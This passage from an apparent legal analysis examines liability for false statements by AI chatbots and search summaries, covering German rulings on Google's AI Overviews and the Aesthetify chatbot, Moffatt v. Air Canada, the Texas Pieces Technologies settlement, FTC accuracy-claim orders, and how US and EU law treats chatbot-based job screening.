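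The two rulings answer different legal questions, although they describe the same product differently and The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents them as opposites. A company infringes a trademark only if it uses the sign in its own commercial communication, for instance to promote its own goods, and Google doesn't sell perfume. Violating someone's right of personality doesn't require promoting anything.

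SKW Schwarz's *KI Flash* (2026), another law firm's analysis, points out that the texts also differed. The Berlin answers largely kept to what the search results contained and linked each statement to its source, whereas the Munich overview added accusations of its own. SKW Schwarz concludes that the rulings are compatible, because both courts asked whether users would see the text as a search result or as an independent statement by the provider. This is persuasive for invented claims but less so for faithful summaries, which the Munich court treated more strictly than its main argument required. Google had relied on negative customer reviews to support some of the accusations, and the court held that Google had made such claims its own by rewording them.

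The appeal court could therefore uphold the order on the narrow ground that no source made the accusation, and reject the broader ground. Google would then be directly liable for the invented link with other firms, but perhaps not for accurately reporting that customers had complained.

### The case against the "own statement" doctrine

Google's defence that its overviews reflect the web fails on the facts in the Munich case, because the cited pages did not connect the publishers with the scams. The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) reports that Google also compares such errors with ordinary search results, which can miss context too. The defence that overviews reflect the web is stronger when an overview repeats a newspaper's mistake and links to the article, because correcting the article may also correct the overview.

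Grünecker objects to the court's distinction. It argues that search engines have long selected, ranked and shortened other people's text, so it is not obvious that writing the result in full sentences should make a search company an author. The firm also cites a European code of practice on marking AI-generated content, which does not treat everything a model writes as its provider's own words. This is weak support because the code is voluntary and covers transparency, not liability for false accusations.

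A better argument is that users may lose useful summaries. People search for a company's name and "scam" to find out whether to trust it, and some companies deserve the warning. Under the Munich approach, Google has to prove that a damaging claim is true, and anonymous reviews are not sufficient proof. Faced with a fine for each violation, Google might stop producing overviews for such searches or leave out criticism that is true but hard to prove. Grünecker warns of such excessive caution.

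The reviews and news reports would still appear as links, which would limit the loss. Google could also attribute a complaint to the customers who made it instead of stating it as fact. The Munich court noted that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible.

The German rulings are less uniform than supporters suggest. Vetrugno sees a "convergence" among courts in Frankfurt, Hamburg, Hamm and Munich, but the plastic surgeons who sued in Frankfurt lost. According to PPC Land, the Frankfurt court accepted in September 2025 that Google could in principle be liable for a false overview, but found that the text about a medical procedure was not false when read as a whole. In Hamburg, xAI did not defend the facts, and the Hamm case arose under competition law. The Munich judgment, the most fully reasoned of these decisions on reputation, is still provisional.

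### Named people in other countries

The best-known disputes in Canada and Australia ended without a court ruling. Ashley MacIsaac dropped his suit against Google over the false claim that he had been convicted of a sexual offence in July 2026, and Brian Hood never took OpenAI to court. Defamation law in both countries favours claimants more than American law does. Claimants generally don't have to prove that the statement was false or that the publisher was at fault, although in Australia they must now show serious harm to their reputation. The main question in MacIsaac's case would probably have been whether Google had published the accusation itself or had only passed on information from the web, the question the Munich court answered.

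The Munich court relied on an EU rule that lets people sue over an online statement in the country where the centre of their interests lies. Someone in the Netherlands could therefore sue Google's Irish company in a Dutch court, without waiting for the Irish regulator as noyb's complainants have to. The rule does not cover xAI, which is an American company. The Hamburg court accepted that case under German rules because Grok's post was in German, replied to a German user and concerned a German association. Courts elsewhere in Europe would apply their own national law to the statement and would not have to follow the Munich ruling.

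## What do businesses that use or advertise these systems answer for?

A business that puts a chatbot on its website is generally responsible for what the chatbot tells customers, even if another company built it. A Canadian tribunal ruled this way against Air Canada in 2024, as did a German court against a cosmetic treatment company in 2026. A business that advertises an accuracy rate needs evidence for the figure before publishing it. The duties can be stricter when generated text is used to judge a person, such as in hiring, but American law has a gap for employers who ask a chatbot themselves.

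### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. That day Moffatt looked for a flight from Vancouver on Air Canada's website and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that passengers who "have already travelled" could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. But the reply linked to a page stating that the airline did not accept such requests after the trip.

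Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an Air Canada employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline did not pay, and Moffatt took the dispute to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which hears small claims. Christopher Rivers decided the case alone and gave his reasons in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024).

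Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which he called "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.

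The claim was for negligent misrepresentation. Moffatt had to show that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that it carelessly made an untrue or misleading statement, and that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement and lost money as a result. Rivers accepted all of this. The link did not excuse Air Canada, because customers have no reason to think one part of a company's website is more trustworthy than another, or to check one against the other. Air Canada also tried to rely on its contract terms but never submitted them.

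Rivers awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt had paid and the bereavement fare. Interest and fees brought the total to $812.02. (Two addition errors of $10 each in the decision cost Moffatt $20.)

A small-claims decision like this does not bind other courts. It may not have concerned generative AI, since Air Canada disclosed nothing about how the chatbot worked and Moffatt used it before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Rivers found the airline careless without evidence of how it had tested the chatbot, whereas the Georgia judge in *Walters* refused to infer negligence from an error alone. The difference is easier to accept because Air Canada wrote its own refund rules and could have compared the chatbot's answers with them, while OpenAI has no list of true facts about everyone.

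If a company's chatbot tells a customer something false about another person, the decision would not help that person, because they did not rely on the answer. They would need defamation or data protection law instead.

### The doctors who were not specialists

Two doctors and social media personalities, "Dr. Rick" and "Dr. Nick", run the German company Aesthetify, according to DLA Piper (2026). Neither is a *Facharzt*, a specialist who has completed recognised further training and passed an examination. On 3 April 2025 the chatbot on the company's website answered three questions about their qualifications. It described them first as specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery, then in aesthetic medicine, then in aesthetic treatments. The last two titles do not exist. Each answer ended with an offer to book an appointment.

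These false statements made the people they described look better, so it was the patients who had reason to object. The consumer organisation Verbraucherzentrale NRW, which has published the judgment, sued under Germany's Unfair Competition Act, which prohibits misleading claims about a trader's qualifications.

Aesthetify had switched the chatbot off as soon as the organisation complained. It then had the chatbot instructed to answer neutrally whenever a question contained the word "Facharzt", and added a filter that removed the word from its answers. Aesthetify admitted the error but refused to pay €260 for the warning letter or to sign an undertaking not to repeat the claims.

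Aesthetify argued that the chatbot worked autonomously, so no human decision lay behind its answers. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm rejected this on 12 May 2026. It relied on a 2021 Federal Court of Justice ruling that treated contracts assembled by software as the work of the company offering the software. Aesthetify had chosen to use the chatbot and set its limits, and the quick repair showed that the company had enough control over it.

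Aesthetify also said that its contractor had trained the chatbot only on the company's own web pages and standard answers, which contained no false claims about the two men. *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that the company would be liable even if the chatbot had received only correct data. That rule is sensible because language models can combine true statements into a false one. Aesthetify's website had at some point advertised the real specialist titles of other doctors who worked there. The chatbot may have attributed those titles to the owners, though the court made no finding about the cause.

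Finally, the company argued that consumers know chatbots make mistakes and would look at the doctors' profiles, which were accurate. The judges knew of no evidence that consumers are generally this cautious. In their view, many consumers trust a computer's answer more than a person's because they think machines make fewer errors. They also thought a company that expected its customers to distrust a chatbot would be unlikely to install one. The judges cited no research on consumers' trust in computers, but their view is consistent with the experiments in which people overestimated a model's accuracy.

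The judges added that Aesthetify would have lost even under the more lenient rules for companies that only contribute to someone else's violation. People considering cosmetic surgery were bound to ask about specialist titles. Preventing the false answers was easy, so the company should have done it before launch, and it was responsible for its contractor's failure to do so. The court left open whether a company is also liable when a user provokes a false answer with a leading question.

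Aesthetify faces a fine of up to €250,000 for each culpable repetition. The court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice because the questions were new, and CMS listed the judgment as not final in June 2026. There appears to have been no ruling on an appeal by early December.

DLA Piper sees the judgment as one of two signs that courts will treat a chatbot's statements like any other text on a company's website. That seems right for statements about the company itself. The company's responsibility is less certain when its chatbot invents something about a stranger, because unfair competition law covers only conduct connected with selling, and the company may know no more about the stranger than the customer does.

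### Dividing the work between provider and deployer

These rulings settle whom the customer can sue. They do not release the company that built the system, and the deployer may be able to recover its losses from that company if their contract allows it.

Under the GDPR, a company's role depends on whether it decides what the data are for. Suppose a recruitment agency uses a provider's model to summarise applicants' CVs. The agency decides why to summarise them, so it is the controller. If the provider only runs the model on the agency's instructions, it is a processor, and their contract must require it, among other things, to help with requests for rectification. If the provider keeps the CVs to train its next model, it becomes a controller for that training because it chose that purpose itself.

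The roles differ when a recruiter types an applicant's name into the consumer version of ChatGPT. OpenAI is the controller for the service, and the recruiter's agency is the controller for what it does with the answer, such as saving it in the applicant's file. The applicant can ask the agency to correct the file, but correcting it does not change the answers ChatGPT gives other recruiters.

Holding a company legally responsible is of little use to the person described unless that company can also fix the error, and often only the system's developer or only the business using it can.

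| Cause of the false statement | Who can fix it | Usual remedy |
|---|---|---|
| A document in the deployer's database is wrong or out of date | Deployer | Correct the document |
| The deployer's records cover two people with the same name | Deployer | Add a customer number or date of birth to each record and request |
| The model adds a fact that is in none of the documents | Provider, though the deployer can check answers against the documents | Further training, or removal of unsupported claims |
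| The provider's web search finds pages about someone else | Provider, though the deployer may be able to limit the search | Restrict the sources, or ask which person the user means |
| An updated model makes errors that the old one did not | Both | Advance notice from the provider, new tests by the deployer |

A deployer can't inspect the model's training, but it can test the model's answers to questions its customers are likely to ask. Aesthetify could have discovered its problem by asking one such question. Rarer errors take more attempts to find, but software can submit the same question 60 times in minutes, which gives about a 95% chance of catching an error that occurs one time in 20.

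The deployer should ask the provider for the information only it can supply, including error rates, details of the safeguards, how to pass on a complaint, and whether the provider will warn it before changing the model. EU law already entitles companies that build on general-purpose models to some documentation. In *Am I hallucinating?*, its summary of the British regulator's 2024 consultation, Slaughter and May says that figures on statistical accuracy are particularly important when the developer does not know how its customers will use the model.

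Providers do not answer for everything a customer might do. *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation* (DiResta, 2026) describes how the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces federal consumer law, set aside an order against Rytr, an AI writing service, in December 2025. The order had barred Rytr from offering a tool for generating customer reviews, because users could publish fake ones. The FTC reasoned that nobody had accused Rytr of writing deceptive material itself, or of knowing or having reason to know that its users would break the law. A provider that has received complaints about a particular misuse could not rely on that reasoning so easily.

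### Advertised hallucination rates

Pieces Technologies, a Texas company, sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for doctors and nurses. Every summary contains statements about a named person, and an invented allergy or diagnosis could affect treatment. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, at least four major Texas hospitals used the product, and Pieces had announced more than 5.4 million summaries.

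Pieces advertised that "critical" hallucinations occurred less than 0.001% of the time and "severe" ones less than once in 100,000, which is the same rate. Texas attorney general Ken Paxton considered the figures "likely inaccurate", Healthcare Dive reported, and thought they might have violated the state's deceptive trade practices law. Pieces settled in September 2024 without admitting wrongdoing. No court examined the evidence, and the company told the HIPAA Journal that its rate was accurate.

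A rate that low is hard to prove. If reviewers check n summaries and find no severe errors, they can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. To support a claim of fewer than one in 100,000, they would have to check about 300,000 summaries and find none. Checking 1,000 and finding none would show only that the rate was below about 0.3%, which is 300 times the advertised figure.

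The number of errors the claim implies also depends on whether the company counts summaries or individual statements. If one in 100,000 summaries contained a severe error, 5.4 million summaries would include 54 with such an error. If the rate were one in 100,000 statements and each summary had 20 statements, there would be about 1,080 severe errors. A buyer cannot tell which rate the company means unless the company defines it.

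Fox, in *Texas AG settles with clinical genAI company*, reports that the settlement requires Pieces to define any such metric and explain how it calculates it, or hire an independent auditor. Pieces must also tell customers about limitations that it knows of or could reasonably discover. The terms last five years, though Pieces can ask the attorney general to end them after one. Pieces paid no money. Singer, Hutnik and colleagues (2024), in *The Eyes of Texas Are on AI*, recommend that businesses use the terms as a list of questions for any AI vendor. For example, a hospital in any state could ask how the vendor defines severe hallucinations and who counted them.

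### Evidence before the claim

The FTC took a similar approach to Workado, which sold a tool for detecting AI-written text. A result from such a tool can amount to an accusation against a student or freelance writer, even though the tool does not generate statements itself. Workado claimed the tool was more than 98% accurate across all types of text.

The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI; Analysis of Proposed Consent Order* (2025) explains what was wrong with that number. The model behind the tool was trained to classify academic writing, but customers mostly submitted marketing text. The model was right about 53% of the time on AI-generated text that was not academic. Chris Mufarrige, who directs consumer protection at the FTC, compared that accuracy to a coin toss.

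According to the FTC, Workado may now advertise the effectiveness of an AI detector only if the claim is not misleading and the company has competent and reliable evidence for it "at the time it is made". Workado must also keep that evidence, notify customers of the settlement and report on its compliance. Hudson Cook's *FTC Issues Final Order Against AI Developer Over False Accuracy Claims* dates the final order to 21 August 2025.

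The timing requirement reflects a general rule of American advertising law. A company that advertises a specific figure implies that it has a basis for that figure. If it has none when the advertisement runs, the advertisement is deceptive even if a later test confirms the figure.

The evidence must also match the use the company advertises. The published biography tests, for example, cover notable people. A provider could fairly report its score on such a test and say who was in it, but using that score to sell a service for checking job applicants, most of whom are not notable, would repeat Workado's mistake.

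The main FTC actions of 2026 against companies selling AI products concerned claims about capabilities and earnings rather than stated error rates. In August the FTC (2026) finalised orders against Cox Media Group and two other firms over "Active Listening", an advertising service that supposedly targeted people based on conversations their smart devices had picked up. DiResta reports that the service used no voice data and consisted of reselling email lists. The FTC also settled with Air AI and FBA Machine, which had promised buyers substantial income. The Air AI judgment was for $18 million, but the defendants could not afford it and will pay $50,000, according to CFO Dive.

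| Company | What it claimed | What the authority alleged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pieces Technologies | Fewer than one severe hallucination in 100,000 | The figure was probably inaccurate | Disclosure duties for five years, no payment |
| Workado | Over 98% accuracy | No adequate evidence, and about 53% on non-academic text | No claims about effectiveness without prior evidence |
| Cox Media Group and two others | Advertising based on overheard conversations | The firms resold email lists | $930,000 in total |
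| Air AI | Buyers were likely to earn substantial income | The company had no support for the claim | Ban on selling business opportunities, $50,000 to pay |
| FBA Machine | Guaranteed income from online shops run with AI | Buyers did not get the promised earnings | The same ban, and a partly suspended judgment of $15.7 million |

In July 2026 the FTC published a draft policy on accuracy in AI. Inside Privacy's *FTC Seeks Comment on Proposed Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy* (2026) explains that the draft mainly targets companies that secretly steer answers towards ideological or other goals. Errors caused by the limits of the technology generally do not raise the same concerns under the draft, but DiResta notes that a company may still deceive consumers if it misrepresents how likely errors are. A provider would therefore be safer under this policy publishing no error rate than an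 understated one, although Canada's regulators counted OpenAI's failure to measure accuracy against the company.

### When a generated answer counts against a person

When true accusations are rare, even a small error rate can make a large share of accusations false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an employer runs 1,000 applicants through a system that looks for criminal records. Thirty applicants have a record, and the system finds 27 of them. It also wrongly attributes a record to 1% of the other 970, or about ten people. The system is right about nearly 99% of the applicants, but more than a quarter of the 37 it flags have no record.

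In the United States, the Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 governs "consumer reporting agencies", companies that supply reports on people for decisions about credit, insurance, employment and similar matters. These agencies must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy" of the information about the person. An agency is not liable for every error, because the duty concerns its procedures. But maximum possible accuracy is a demanding goal, and many courts hold that a report can fail the standard by being misleading even if each statement is literally true. Bing's paragraph about Jeffery Battle would be a natural example of such a report if it appeared in a background check.

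The credit agency TransUnion lost a jury trial over a similar mistake. It had compared only first and last names with a government list of suspected terrorists and drug traffickers, and marked law-abiding people as possible matches. In 2021 the Supreme Court let 1,853 people keep their claims under the accuracy rule because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. Another 6,332 could not sue in federal court because nobody outside the company had seen the alerts in their files. In Europe, noyb takes the opposite view of false data that a company stores but shows to no one.

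The Act's main weakness for chatbots is its scope. For example, an accountant named Daniel Reed might apply for a job in Ohio. The manager types his name into a general chatbot and asks whether his background includes anything the company should know. The chatbot finds a news report about another Daniel Reed, who went to prison for fraud, and combines the two men's details as if they were one person. The manager rejects the application.

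The accuracy rule probably does not apply here. It covers consumer reporting agencies, which are businesses that regularly assemble or evaluate information about people in order to supply consumer reports to others for a fee. The chatbot's provider would argue that it sells a general tool and does not intend anyone to use it for hiring. The manager's question resembles an ordinary web search, so the Act would probably not require the company to tell Reed about it either.

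Terms that prohibit use in hiring would support the provider's argument, but may not be enough if the provider knows customers ignore them. In 2012 the people-search site Spokeo paid $800,000 to settle FTC allegations that it had marketed profiles to recruiters without following the Act. Spokeo had already changed its terms to forbid such use, but the FTC alleged that it had not made sure existing customers complied.

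American law gives Reed the least protection when the employer consults the model directly, even though this is the least suitable way to screen him. He has more protection if the employer buys a report on him from a screening company that uses the same model. The screening company is very likely a consumer reporting agency, and it would struggle to defend a search by name alone as a reasonable procedure. The employer must get Reed's written permission before obtaining the report. If it plans to reject him because of the report, it must first give him a copy and a summary of his rights. Reed can then point out that he is not the man in the article, and the agency generally has 30 days to investigate.

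Quebec's accuracy duty applies to decisions about people, so Reed could complain there about the employer itself. His rejection would be the kind of evidence the province's regulator lacked when it investigated OpenAI.

In the EU, the employer would be a controller and would have to meet a high standard under the GDPR's accuracy principle, because it would be using the data to screen applicants. The GDPR also restricts solely automated decisions that have serious effects. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit agency's automated score can count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. A screening company whose software ranks applicants therefore could not always claim that only the employer makes the decision.

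A careful employer would open the article, compare the age and profession of the man in it with Reed's, and ask Reed about anything that still seemed to match. In Europe, Reed could also request a copy of the data the employer holds about him. But if the manager read the chatbot's answer and closed the window, the employer may have no record of it to give him.
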